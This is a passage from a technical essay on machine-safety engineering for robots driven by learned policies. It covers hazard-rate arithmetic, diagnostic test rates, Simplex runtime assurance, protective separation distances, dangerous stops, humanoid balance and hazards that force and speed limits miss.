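The part in square brackets is the probability that a demand arrives after the fault but before the next test. It depends only on Dτ, the average number of demands between tests. When Dτ is small, the probability is roughly Dτ/2, so halving the demands halves the risk. When Dτ is large, the probability approaches 1, because a demand almost always arrives between the fault and the next test. The hazard rate then levels off at λ.

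With λ at 10⁻⁶ per hour and one full test a year, the fleet figures are:

| Demands on each robot | Dτ | Hazard rate | Accidents per 10,000 robots per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 15 minutes | 16,000 | 1.00 λ | 40 |
| Every working day | 250 | 0.996 λ | 39.8 |
| Ten times a year | 10 | 0.90 λ | 36 |
| Once a year | 1 | 0.37 λ | 15 |
| Once in 10 years | 0.1 | 0.05 λ | 2 |
| Once in 25 years | 0.04 | 0.02 λ | 0.8 |

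Treating the policy as permanently failed puts the robot in the top row. Suppose the real policy makes a dangerous mistake only once a day instead of on each of its 64 daily approaches. Giving it full credit would lower the estimate by 0.2 accidents a year across the whole fleet. To halve the hazard rate, the policy would have to cut demands to about 1.6 a year by behaving safely on 9,999 of every 10,000 approaches.

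This is the main numerical argument for giving the policy no credit. Where people and robots meet daily, the designer gives up almost nothing and doesn't have to defend an estimate of how the policy behaves. ISO 13849-1 omits the factor in brackets. IEC explains that the standard's method assumes high or continuous demand, where the PFH of most designs barely depends on the demand rate.

The bottom row shows how much credit could reduce the risk. One demand in 25 years corresponds to 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit on credit for an ordinary controller under IEC 61508, and would reduce the fleet figure fiftyfold. But showing that the policy is that good would take an enormous number of test hours.

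Being fairly confident of a low failure rate is not enough either. In an example from Littlewood and Povyakalo, an assessor is 95% confident that a complex channel fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and 95% confident that a simple channel has less than a 1% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two limits gives one in 10 million. But the assessor may be wrong about both channels at once, and allowing for that raises the upper bound on the probability of failure to about 0.05. With no credit for the complex channel, the bound is about 0.06, so the claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands lowers it by only about a sixth.

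Giving the policy credit lowers the bound on risk far more if the assessor is certain of some upper limit. In a second version of the example, the assessor is also sure that the complex channel fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, and that the simple channel has no more than a 10% chance of being imperfect. The bound then falls to 10⁻⁵, compared with about 0.015 without credit. An upper limit that nobody doubts is the hardest thing to get for a learned policy.

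### Why rare visits may not reduce the risk

Multiplying the 40 accidents by the share of the time that anyone is near a robot can be misleading. Suppose the robots work in closed-off storage areas that one technician enters for a minute each week. Over 50 working weeks, that is 50 minutes out of 4,000 hours, or one part in 4,800. The multiplication then gives one accident in 120 years for the whole fleet.

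The true figure could be about 39 a year. If the stop fails on Monday night while the area is empty, nobody notices, and it is still broken when the technician comes in on Thursday. With 50 visits between annual tests, Dτ is 50 and the hazard rate is 0.98 λ. The length of each visit makes no difference, because a permanently failed policy is assumed to strike as soon as somebody is in reach.

A hidden fault persists while the robot keeps working, so multiplying by the time share isn't reasonable here. It would be if a failure lasted only a moment, or if the robot shut down whenever its stop failed. Testing more often does lower the risk. If the robots tested the whole stop every working day, there would be 0.2 visits between tests, and the fleet figure would drop to just under four. A complete test immediately before each visit would lower it further.

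The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 only partly accounts for this problem. It lowers the required performance level by one step when people seldom enter the danger zone, where "seldom" can mean anything from every 20 minutes to once a year. For a single-channel stop with an annual test, the hazard rate is nearly the same over most of that range. If many people take turns entering, rare visits reduce the risk to each person but not the number of accidents. Before relying on low exposure, a designer should therefore check how long a fault could stay hidden.

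### Why the calculation must assume that people trust the robot

Workers would soon avoid a robot that lunged at everyone, either by taking another route or by keeping well back and watching it. If the designer included this reaction in the calculation, the permanently failed policy could appear safer than a good one.

Suppose workers avoid the lunging robot so thoroughly that someone comes within reach only once a year. The formula then gives 15 accidents a year for a fleet of these robots. If the policy instead behaves well on 99.9% of approaches, workers trust it and keep passing every 15 minutes, so it still makes 16 dangerous mistakes a year. For that fleet, the formula gives 37 or 38 accidents a year. Treating the policy as permanently failed gives the lower figure here, so it is no longer an upper bound on accidents.

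To keep the bound valid, the designer has to combine the worst commands with the behaviour of people who have no reason to expect them. The workers in the calculation walk close to the robot, turn their backs on it and don't jump out of the way. This combination could occur with a real robot, though not for long, because the workers would learn to expect danger. A policy could behave perfectly for three years, giving workers a reason to feel safe beside the robot, and then make its first dangerous mistake the day after the stop failed. The maximum over all ways of commanding the robot already includes this behaviour.

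The designer also can't count on someone noticing that something is wrong. A robot with a permanently failed policy and a broken stop would probably hit a shelf before it hit a person, and someone would then take it out of service. A policy that usually works well would not give that warning.

Workers may also come to trust the stop. If a robot halts whenever they step in front of it, some will start doing so without looking. Exposure measured before the robot arrived could therefore be too low, and the designer should use the exposure expected once people have got used to the robot.

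### What continuous demand does to diagnostic tests

Many safety devices use diagnostic tests to find hidden faults during operation. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect. If a single channel has a dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the tests detect 90% of those failures, IEC's formula gives a PFH of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

That reduction is only valid if the test finds the fault, and the robot reaches its safe state, before the next demand. With a permanently failed policy, a demand exists whenever somebody is within reach. If a worker stands next to the robot for ten minutes, there is no gap between demands in which a test could run. A fault that appears during those minutes can injure the worker before a slow test finds it. In the worst case, the tests provide no reduction, and the rate goes back up to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

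ISO 13849-1 deals with this most explicitly for Category 2, its name for a single channel with separate test equipment. DGUV reports that under the 2023 edition, every Category 2 design must either run its tests at least 100 times as often as demands occur, or test when a demand occurs and still prevent the harm. An annex allows an exception for tests that run only 25 times as often.

At 100 tests per demand, Dτ is 0.01, and the formula above shows that a demand arrives before the next test for about 0.5% of detectable faults. At 25 tests per demand, the share is 2%. IEC 62061, the other main standard for machine safety functions, allows ten tests per demand for single channels, which raises the share to about 5%.

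Even at high demand rates, giving the policy no credit makes the engineering harder because the robot must test more often. If the policy caused one demand per 16-hour day, a Category 2 test every nine or ten minutes would be enough. If every approach counts as a demand and people come by every 15 minutes, the robot has to run the test every nine seconds. If someone works beside the robot continuously, no test rate is high enough, and the design can only rely on the second condition.

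The equipment has to be fast to meet this requirement. Process safety time is the IEC's term for the period between a failure that could cause harm and the moment by which the machine must have finished responding. If the arm is half a metre from a worker and moves at one metre per second, that period is half a second. A test that runs every tenth of a second, followed by a stop that takes three tenths, just fits. The test also has to trigger the stop, because a warning light is not enough for PL d.

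The lookup table in ISO 13849-1 assumes that Category 2 tests always come in time. ISO's *Markov model-based PFH calculation* (2026), a technical report that accompanies the standard, has formulas that cover other test rates as well. These formulas are the better choice for a designer who can't show that the tests will always come in time.

A second channel removes most of the difficulty. If either of two channels can stop the robot, one fault does not disable the stop, and the tests have until the second channel fails to find it. That usually takes years, so it hardly matters how often people approach. For two identical channels, IEC gives

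PFH = (1 − β)² λ² [(1 − DC) T₁ + DC × T₂] + βλ

where β is the share of failures that hit both channels through a common cause, DC is the diagnostic coverage, T₁ is the useful life and T₂ is the time between tests. The demand rate does not appear. With λ at 5 × 10⁻⁷, β at 2%, 90% coverage, a 20-year life and one test a day, the PFH is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Testing every hour instead would make almost no difference. About 70% of the result comes from the last term, for common causes, which these tests do nothing to reduce.

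Some tests in two-channel equipment depend on how often the policy triggers the stop. Monitoring can often detect a stuck contactor only when the contactor is supposed to switch, so a policy that rarely triggers the stop rarely tests the contactor. For non-electronic parts that need such a test, IEC requires one at least every 12 months at SIL 2 (PL d) and at least every month at SIL 3 (PL e). A robot that stops forty times a shift tests its contactors far more often than that. If a better policy reduces the stops to a few a year, the operator has to schedule the tests instead.

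## Can the safety functions stop the robot whatever the policy does?

The safety functions can stop the robot whatever the policy does, provided the robot never enters a state from which it is too late to stop. The PFH doesn't cover this condition, because it measures only how often the stop fails, not how often it works as designed but acts too late.

### The condition for soundness

Call a state *recoverable* if a protective stop that begins there brings the robot to its safe state without injuring anyone on the way. The state includes the robot's position, speed, posture and load, and where people are. The stop can't begin immediately, since the scanner takes time to detect someone and the safety controller takes time to react, and the policy is still in control during that time. The argument is therefore sound only if, from every state inside the envelope and for every command the policy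 could issue during the detection and reaction time, the robot is still in a recoverable state when the stop takes over. In symbols:

x(T; x₀, u, w) ∈ R for every x₀ in E, every u and every w

Here E is the set of states inside the envelope, R is the set of recoverable states and T is the detection and reaction time. x(T; x₀, u, w) is the robot's state at time T if it starts at x₀, the policy issues the commands u and people move as described by w. The condition also requires that nobody is injured before time T.

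A robot can be within its permitted limits when it is already too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash.

The same arithmetic works for the example robot. If it drives at speed v towards a machine tool at distance d and can brake at a rate a, it stops in time when v²/(2a) ≤ d. At a distance of one metre, with braking at 2 m/s², the highest safe speed is 2.0 m/s. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to engage and the robot holds its speed until then, the limit falls to 1.8 m/s. But if the policy is treated as permanently failed, the designer must assume that the robot accelerates during that delay. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s², the limit is 1.6 m/s. A designer who chose 1.8 m/s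 would be relying on the policy not to accelerate, probably without noticing.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

Control engineers developed this way of using an untrusted controller in the 1990s and 2000s and called it Simplex. Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* traces it to Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University. A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches to the simple controller when necessary. On the example robot, the policy is the complex controller, the stop circuit is the simple one, and the scanner, speed monitor and safety controller make up the decision module.

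In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. A computer can safely run a fast, unverified sorting routine if it checks that the result is in order and falls back on a slow, verified routine when it isn't. With a physical machine, there may be no way to check whether a command is correct, but Sha argues that the machine can still execute it safely if the simple controller can handle the resulting state. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older 747.

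Runtime assurance is the broader term for systems that monitor an unverified controller and override it when safety requires. The controller can be a person, as in a case Hobbs and colleagues describe. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to calculate whether the aircraft could still pull up, so nobody had to predict how an unconscious pilot would fly.

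Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller, so treating a policy as permanently failed goes further than they advise. Their warning is sensible in practice, because the safety guarantee depends on a model of the machine that could be wrong, and a good policy will rarely put the machine in a situation where the error matters.

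### How reachability analysis finds recoverable states

Engineers can use reachability analysis to compute which states are recoverable. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The computer lays a grid over all possible states and marks those that violate a safety constraint, such as those in which the robot is touching someone. It then steps back in time and marks every state from which no control action can avoid the marked region. The worst-case version assumes the worst possible disturbances, which can include people's movements. When the marked region stops growing, the unmarked states are the largest safe set.

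The difficulty is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, a robot moving along a line, whose two variables are position and speed, needs 10,000 points. An arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and needs 10²⁴ points.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) says that computing such sets exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear systems, which include most robots. Researchers often approximate the sets with neural networks, but then lose the guarantee. Deliberately underestimating the set doesn't necessarily restore the guarantee, because there may be no command that keeps the robot inside the smaller set.

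A protective stop avoids most of this difficulty because it involves only one manoeuvre. For a wheeled robot, standstill is also an obvious safe state. The designer can check a starting state by simulating or measuring the stop from there, without searching through every possible control action. The designer can also use an envelope that is smaller and simpler in shape than the largest safe set, although the robot may then have to drive more slowly or stop earlier.

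A standard way to allow for the delay before the simple controller takes over is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin and switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) bases the margin on the fastest possible change of state and the length of one time step. The method does not rely on the complex controller behaving safely, because the margin covers the worst it could do before the next check.

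*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a design for robots driven by vision-language-action models. Engineers must verify the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in the operating envelope, so that the robot can brake whenever it has no other permissible action. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also concludes that safe switching depends on how well engineers have characterised the recoverable region. For a robot that works near people, much of that characterisation means working out how far away people must be when the stop is triggered.

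### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gave a formula for this distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the specification's formulas into Annex L. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) marks that annex as normative, so it forms part of the requirements. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes the formula from the specification as

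S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. It equals v_h(T_r + T_s), where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the stopping time.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, or v_r × T_r, where v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- S_s is how far the robot moves while braking. If it slows at a constant rate, this is ½ × v_r × T_s.
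- C is the intrusion distance, which allows for a part of the body getting past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d allows for error in the measured position of the person.
- Z_r allows for error in the position of the robot.

The person's movement counts until the robot has stopped, because the gap keeps closing while the robot brakes. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that a controller that uses only the current distance is therefore not conservative.

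The table compares two robots. One has a speed limit of 1.0 m/s and takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and the other has a speed limit of 2.0 m/s and takes 0.5 seconds. Both calculations use a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a total of 0.2 metres for the last three terms.

| | Limit 1.0 m/s, stop 0.3 s | Limit 2.0 m/s, stop 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
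| Robot's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.20 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 2.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required distance | **1.09 m** | **1.86 m** |

At the lower speed, the person covers far more of the distance than the robot does, so the result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small, which gives 0.35 metres for a slow robot arm. At 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need 0.53 metres, and it would need more if someone ran at it.

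The 0.2-metre margin is also small for a scanner that detects only legs. A worker standing outside the zone can lean or reach more than 0.2 metres into it, so the example robot would probably need a larger value of C.

### Which speed to use

When the policy gets no credit, v_r has to be the highest speed the safety functions permit, not the speed the policy usually commands. Suppose the policy normally slows to 0.5 m/s near people. With the same braking rate as in the first column, the formula would give a distance of only 0.69 metres. If the designer used that distance and the policy then approached someone at 1.0 m/s, the robot could still be moving at about 0.7 m/s when it hit them, even with every safety function working correctly.

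The designer can use a lower speed in the calculation if a safety function measures it. For example, some robots adjust the size of the zone to their current speed. This does not rely on the policy as long as safety-rated electronics measure the speed. The calculation must still allow for what the policy could do after the last measurement.

That applies to a fixed speed limit too, because a speed monitor reacts only after the robot has exceeded the limit. If the robot is moving at exactly 1.0 m/s when a worker enters the zone, and the policy accelerates it at 2 m/s² during the 0.1-second reaction time, it reaches 1.2 m/s before it begins to brake. The required distance rises from 1.09 to 1.26 metres. The designer can enlarge the zone, set the monitor's threshold lower or limit the acceleration in hardware.

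The speed must also be that of whichever part of the robot could hit someone. If the monitor measures only wheel speed, the policy could drive the base forward at 1.0 m/s while swinging the arm forward at another 1.0 m/s. The gripper would then approach the worker at 2.0 m/s, and the second column of the table would be more accurate than the first. The designer must measure the distance from the gripper at full reach, not from the front of the base.

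All this makes the zone bigger, so the robot stops more often and gets less work done.

### When the stopping data no longer hold

The stopping time normally comes from a data sheet or from tests on a new robot, but it can change. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, payload, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors among the factors that change the required separation during operation. In its worked example, a robot needs 1.90 metres of separation under the original assumptions, so a measured 2.0 metres looks sufficient. With values for the current conditions, the robot is 0.86 metres too close.

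The example robot shows how such a difference can arise. If its brakes can apply a fixed force, the stopping time increases in proportion to the total mass. If worn brakes supply half the force, the stopping time doubles. With the speed limit still at 1.0 m/s, the required distances are:

| Condition | Stopping time | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0.3 s | 1.09 m |
| Load adds a third to the total mass | 0.4 s | 1.30 m |
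| Brakes supply half the force | 0.6 s | 1.72 m |
| Both | 0.8 s | 2.14 m |

Most of the increase comes from the worker walking for longer while the robot brakes. With half the braking force, the robot travels 0.15 metres further, and the worker walks another 0.48 metres.

If a wheeled robot can brake hard enough to skid, grip determines its stopping distance, and a patch of oil may lengthen that distance more than a heavy workpiece would. A load carried high up could also make the robot tip over if it brakes too hard. The designer therefore has to test the worst combination of load, arm position and floor, which may not be the one with the greatest mass.

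The payload is a particular problem because the policy chooses what to pick up. Zhong and colleagues exclude unmodelled payloads, sensor blind spots and non-rigid obstacles from their guarantee. The payload exclusion would leave a gap in an argument that gives the policy no credit, because a permanently failed policy might well pick up an object that is too heavy. The designer can close this gap by testing with the heaviest load the robot can physically lift, or by adding a safety function that measures the load and prevents the robot from driving if the load exceeds the tested value.

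Tests on a new robot don't cover brake wear, so it needs a different solution. One approach is for independent electronics to time every protective stop and keep the robot out of service if a stop takes longer than the calculation allows. If the designer has used 0.4 seconds in the formula and new brakes need 0.3, wear can add 0.1 seconds before the robot is taken out of service. The brakes of a robot that rarely stops from full speed would need scheduled tests, just as its contactors do.

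Even an accurate stopping time isn't enough to determine the stopping distance, because the factor of ½ in the formula assumes constant deceleration. If the robot kept going at nearly full speed for most of the 0.3 seconds and then stopped sharply, it would travel almost 0.30 metres instead of 0.15, and the required distance would approach 1.24 metres. Measuring the stopping distance directly avoids this error.

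### When stopping is itself dangerous

A stop can drop a load, hold a robot against someone's chest or make a robot fall over, so standstill is not always the safe state assumed so far. Under the condition above, states in which a stop would cause such harm are not recoverable by stopping. The designer has to keep the robot out of them or give the safety function a safer action than stopping.

A load can fall if the stop cuts the power to a magnetic or vacuum gripper. The usual solution is a gripper with springs that hold it closed without power, along with brakes on the arm's joints that keep the arm from sagging. Another option is to cut power to the motors but not to the gripper, which makes the gripper's power supply part of the safety argument. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on holding position and on the loss of power. None of these measures helps if the policy commands the gripper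 to open above somebody's foot. Preventing that requires separate protection, such as a rule in the safety controller that the gripper can open only over a machine tool.

If the robot has pinned a worker against a machine tool, stopping it with the brakes on may keep the worker pinned. The safest action might be to back away, but the safety argument can't rely on the policy to do that because it assumes the policy has failed, and a preset retreat could injure someone standing behind the robot. The separation distance is meant to prevent clamping. As a backup, the designer can limit the force the robot can apply, or make sure that colleagues can push the arm away after a stop. An ISO standard includes a clause on moving a robot without drive power.

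A permanently failed policy makes dangerous stops a bigger problem, because its actions can determine when they happen. It could swing a heavy workpiece overhead and then steer towards a pallet, so that the scanner triggers a hard stop while the workpiece is still overhead. The scanner and brakes would both have worked correctly. An analysis that treats a dangerous stop as a rare coincidence therefore assumes that the policy won't cause one.

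False alarms matter for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of harmful interventions by a monitor with an inequality similar to the one for missed violations:

false-alarm rate ≤ M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2

M₂ again covers shared mechanisms. P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause false alarms, and F_B2 is how often it would raise them if it had such a flaw. They say that either P_B2 must be very low, perhaps 10⁻⁶, or the consequences of a false alarm must be modest. Testing that reveals no false alarms could ease this requirement by supporting a low F_B2. A wheeled robot with a secure load loses only a few seconds of work in an unnecessary stop, so its designer can accept a sensitive scanner. That reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that might fall on someone when it stops.

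### Robots that have to balance

Legged robots are the hardest case because a walking humanoid falls when it loses power, whereas brakes can hold a wheeled machine still. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap". The main machinery standards generally assume that a machine becomes safe when it stops or loses power, but a humanoid has to keep computing and moving its joints to stand still.

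Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out how much of the usual safety equipment still works. A light curtain guards the cell's open side, and a safety controller sends the stop command to the robot by radio. Engineers can assess everything up to that command with established methods. Ordinary software on the robot then receives the command and commands the robot's own walking policy to bring it to a balanced halt, and nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for that part.

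For comparison, they cite a conventional emergency stop from Siemens in which two contactors cut the power. The contactors have a PFH of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹, well within PL e. The humanoid has no contactors in this position because cutting the power would make it fall. A performance level applies to the whole chain, so the certified light curtain and controller are not enough to give the robot one.

Stopping more quickly doesn't always help either, because too abrupt a halt can push the robot beyond what its balance controller can correct. The robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but generally has to finish the step first if one foot is in the air. The separation formula must therefore use the stopping time for the worst moment in a step, and a permanently failed policy should be assumed to require a stop at that moment.

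Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the mechanical stop and give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds. That total seems too low. It matches their figures only if the radio delay is 39 milliseconds, the longest they measured, but the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. With a delay of 192 milliseconds, the total is about 1.27 seconds. At 1.6 m/s, a person would cover 2.0 metres before the robot stopped, rather than 1.8. Neither distance includes an allowance for the robot's own movement or for reaching through the curtain.

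They also cut the radio connection in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but if the true chance of a fall were one in five, twelve trials without a fall would still happen about 7% of the time. The walking policy was also working in every trial, so the results can't show what would happen if it failed.

For this reason, the no-credit argument can't use a balanced halt that depends on the learned walking policy. If that policy gets no credit, the safety function can't guarantee that the robot will stay upright, so it can't rely on standing still as a safe state. The argument could still give no credit to a separate learned policy for the arms and the route, but the walking controller would then have to be assessed as part of the stop. Ding and colleagues also discuss adding a learned monitor that predicts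 whether the robot can still stop safely. The monitor may prevent some falls, but it doesn't solve this problem, because its output is a probability from another learned component.

The remaining option is to accept that the robot may fall and keep people out of the way. This requires either a physical barrier or a separation distance that accounts for how far the robot could topple and how far anything it might throw or knock over could travel. Ding and colleagues recommend treating faults in the balancing policy as fall hazards that need physical protection. They also suggest restricting walking speed and limiting how often the robot has to stop.

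As of August 2026, Ding and colleagues found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids and no standard that covers how a balancing robot responds to a stop command. They present their cell as a feasibility study and do not claim a performance level for the whole system.

### American Airlines Flight 903

An aircraft can't stop in midair, and a monitor that does exactly what its designers specified can still make a bad situation worse, as happened on American Airlines Flight 903. On May 12, 1997, the Airbus A300 was levelling off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. According to the official findings reproduced by NTSB Reports (1997), an independent database of US accident investigations, the crew let the airspeed fall too low and the aircraft stalled. It rolled and pitched for about 34 seconds before the crew recovered at around 13,000 feet. One passenger was seriously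 injured.

During the upset on Flight 903, the main flight displays disappeared for two or three seconds, leaving only the standby instruments. The first officer said that the displays vanished "when the situation was at its gravest". The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains that the computers driving the displays reset themselves and ran a self-test if the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, which was one of the signs used to detect unreliable data. In this case the data were accurate, because the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

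The monitor didn't cause the stall, and the crew recovered without the displays. But the reset removed information the pilots badly needed, and the NTSB asked for a software change to prevent resets during an upset. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor had not failed. Its designers had chosen a poor indicator, since a high roll rate can mean either bad data or a real emergency. Proving that the software met its specification would not have revealed the problem.

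Robot designers can make the same mistake when they decide which sensor readings are implausible. Suppose the example robot's safety controller treats any jump in wheel speed above a set threshold as a sensor fault, ignores the reading and spends half a second restarting the sensor. The threshold may cause no trouble in years of normal driving, because a good policy doesn't accelerate that hard. A permanently failed policy might accelerate that hard with a worker in front of the robot, and the controller would then discard a correct reading when it was needed. The designer should base the threshold on what the motors can physically do, and have the robot brake while the sensor restarts.

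## Which dangers do the safety functions not detect?

Safety functions mostly measure the robot's position, speed and force. They don't detect what the robot is holding, how well it has stacked a load or whether it has just started another machine. A permanently failed policy could therefore injure someone while every safety function works correctly and every reading stays within its limit.

### What the safety functions measure

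DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide to robots that may touch people, lists what such robots usually need to monitor: force or torque, speed, and position. The scanner on the example robot adds separation, and switches on the machine tools detect whether their guard doors are closed. Someone can still get hurt while all of these stay within their limits:

| Quantity measured | Harm that can still occur |
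|---|---|
| Position | The arm stacks heavy workpieces badly inside its permitted space, and they fall on someone an hour later |
| Speed | The arm slowly tips out a container of hot liquid, which splashes beyond the scanner's zone |
| Separation | The gripper lets go of a round steel bar too early, and the bar rolls out of the zone into someone's ankles |
| Force | Where the design allows contact, the arm presses a blade against a worker's hand no harder than it may press a blunt surface |
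| Guard state | The door of one machine is closed, but the arm presses the start button of an older machine that a technician is reaching into |

A protective stop cannot prevent harm from the badly stacked load. When the load falls, the robot may already be standing still, or it may be working in another aisle, where its scanner no longer covers the area around the load.

The arm may hold the steel bar in the right place but let go a second before the machine's clamp closes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, includes steps in the wrong order among its 13 hazard categories, along with heat and excessive force. Neither a speed limit nor a scanner checks the order of steps.

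The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an "action-consequence gap", meaning that the same command can have different physical consequences depending on the state of the world. For example, opening the gripper is harmless above a closed clamp but dangerous above an open one. An analysis of the robot's motion alone can't distinguish the two cases.

### A knife within the force limit

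Suppose the designer wants people to work beside the arm while it loads a machine. The scanner would keep stopping the robot, so near the machine the designer relies on a force limit instead. If the policy then makes the arm pick up a knife that a technician left on the bench, the knife could cut someone without the arm exceeding the force limit.

DGUV's force limit for clamping a hand or finger is 140 N, about the weight of 14 kg. ISO adopted DGUV's table of limits in TS 15066. According to Robotiq, a maker of robot grippers, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps the 140 N figure in Annex M, which is informative (not mandatory).

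If the knife touches the hand over an area of 1 mm², then

pressure = force / area = 140 N / 1 mm² = 140 N/mm²

The same table has separate pressure limits, which for clamped hands and fingers range from 190 N/cm² (1.9 N/mm²) on the back of the hand to 300 N/cm² (3.0 N/mm²) on the pad of the forefinger. The knife's pressure is 47 to 74 times these limits, even though the force is exactly at its limit. To stay within the pressure limits, the arm could press on that edge with no more than 1.9 to 3.0 N, the weight of 200 to 300 grams.

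For a brief bump, the table doubles both the force and the pressure limits for the hand. A robot that used the full 280 N allowed would therefore exceed the pressure limits by the same factor as in a clamp.

The factor doesn't describe how badly the knife would cut. DGUV's pressure limits come from tests on 100 people and mark the point where pressure begins to hurt. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, notes that the specification's force values are for blunt contacts and its pressure values for semi-sharp ones, so neither set was meant for a blade. An area of 1 mm² is also large for a knife edge, which makes the calculated pressure low. If the edge were 0.01 mm wide and touched 10 mm of skin, the area would be 0.1 mm² and the pressure 1,400 N/mm².

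The newer ISO/DTR 21260, a draft technical report from July 2025, would not fill the gap. It proposes contact limits for machinery in general, but excludes sharp surfaces, electrical hazards, very hot or cold surfaces and injuries that follow the first contact, such as those from a fall. The smallest contact area it evaluates is 0.8 cm², which is 80 times the area of the knife edge in the example. ISO has since referred the draft back to its committee.

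The robot normally measures force, not pressure. DGUV explains that monitoring the force also limits the pressure, provided the designer has accounted for the shape of the edges that could touch someone. With an ordinary program, the designer knows those shapes because the robot always handles the same parts. A robot running a learned policy can pick up something nobody planned for, and the force sensor gives the same reading for a knife as for a rubber block. Robotiq likewise limits its test result to the gripper's standard fingers and warns that sharp edges could change it.

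The designer also cannot argue that the policy handles knives gently. DGUV applies the no-credit rule in a guide written for conventional programs. It tells testers to disregard any limit on force or speed that is not a safety function, by switching it off or assuming the worst case.

Engineers have known about the problem since the first collaborative robots. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot is still acceptable when its job is to handle a knife. Axelent, which makes machine guards, gives a more extreme example in which the robot holds a syringe of poison, so its speed and force hardly matter.

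### What no credit implies for an uncovered hazard

The PFH bounds the risk only for hazards that a safety function covers. For any other hazard, nothing prevents the policy's worst command from injuring the person, so the designer has to count an injury every time the hazard is reachable.

If somebody comes within reach of the arm every 15 minutes, the upper bound is 16,000 stab injuries per robot per year. For a hazard covered by the PL d stop, the figure is at most 0.004. The bound of 16,000 is valid, but nobody expects that many injuries, and it is useless because no assessor could accept a robot based on it.

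A designer therefore can't quote the PFH of the stop as the risk of the whole robot without first checking for hazards the safety functions don't cover. The designer doesn't have to list the policy's possible errors, but does have to list what the robot could pick up, pour, press, drop or leave behind. The list has to start from everything within the arm's reach, because a policy treated as permanently failed can't be assumed to keep to its assigned job. The objects in an aisle are easier to survey than the errors of a network, but the survey goes out of date whenever somebody leaves a new tool on a bench.

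For each hazard on the list, the designer can remove it, add a safety function for it, keep people away from it, or stop claiming that the safety argument does not rely on the policy.

### Applying the options to the example robot

**Removing the hazard** works well for sharp and hot objects. The factory can lock its knives away, take the burrs off freshly cut workpieces and let hot parts cool before they reach the robot. Racks with a separate deep slot for each workpiece make bad stacking unlikely. KANBrief (2023), the newsletter of the German commission KAN, reports that the revision of ISO 10218 similarly requires designers to minimise corners, edges and protrusions and to limit the temperature of surfaces people can touch.

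To keep the policy from starting other machines, the designer has to leave out any data channel that carries a start command. The arm could still press a start button, so every one within its reach also needs a cover or a key that the gripper can't operate.

Some hazards come from the task itself, such as the weight of a steel workpiece. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for robots that rely on force limits near people.

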